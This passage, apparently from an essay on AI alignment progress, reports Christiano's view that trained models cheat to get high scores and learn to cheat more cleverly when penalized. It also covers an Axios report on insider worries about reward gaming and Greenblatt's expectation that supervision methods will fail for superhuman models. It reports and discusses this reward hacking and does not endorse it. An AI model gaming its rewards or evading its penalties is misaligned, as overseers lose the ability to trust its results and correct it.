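Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, is also pessimistic about current methods. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think any available fix is reliable yet. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical approach as a backup in case today's methods fail completely. Wentworth and Christiano have very different views of the field, but both want more work on problems that current methods leave open.

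In November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article lists reinforcement learning as the first problem, because more capable models are better at gaming their rewards. Some insiders thought this was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, and gives no figure for how many employees agree. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the report covers models that outsiders can't test, and neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

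Whether research is moving fast enough also depends on how quickly companies build stronger models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable systems had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He expects many of these methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability. He has also written that political will, international coordination and much more investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. On that view, the same pace of research could be too slow for models released next year but adequate if companies wait.
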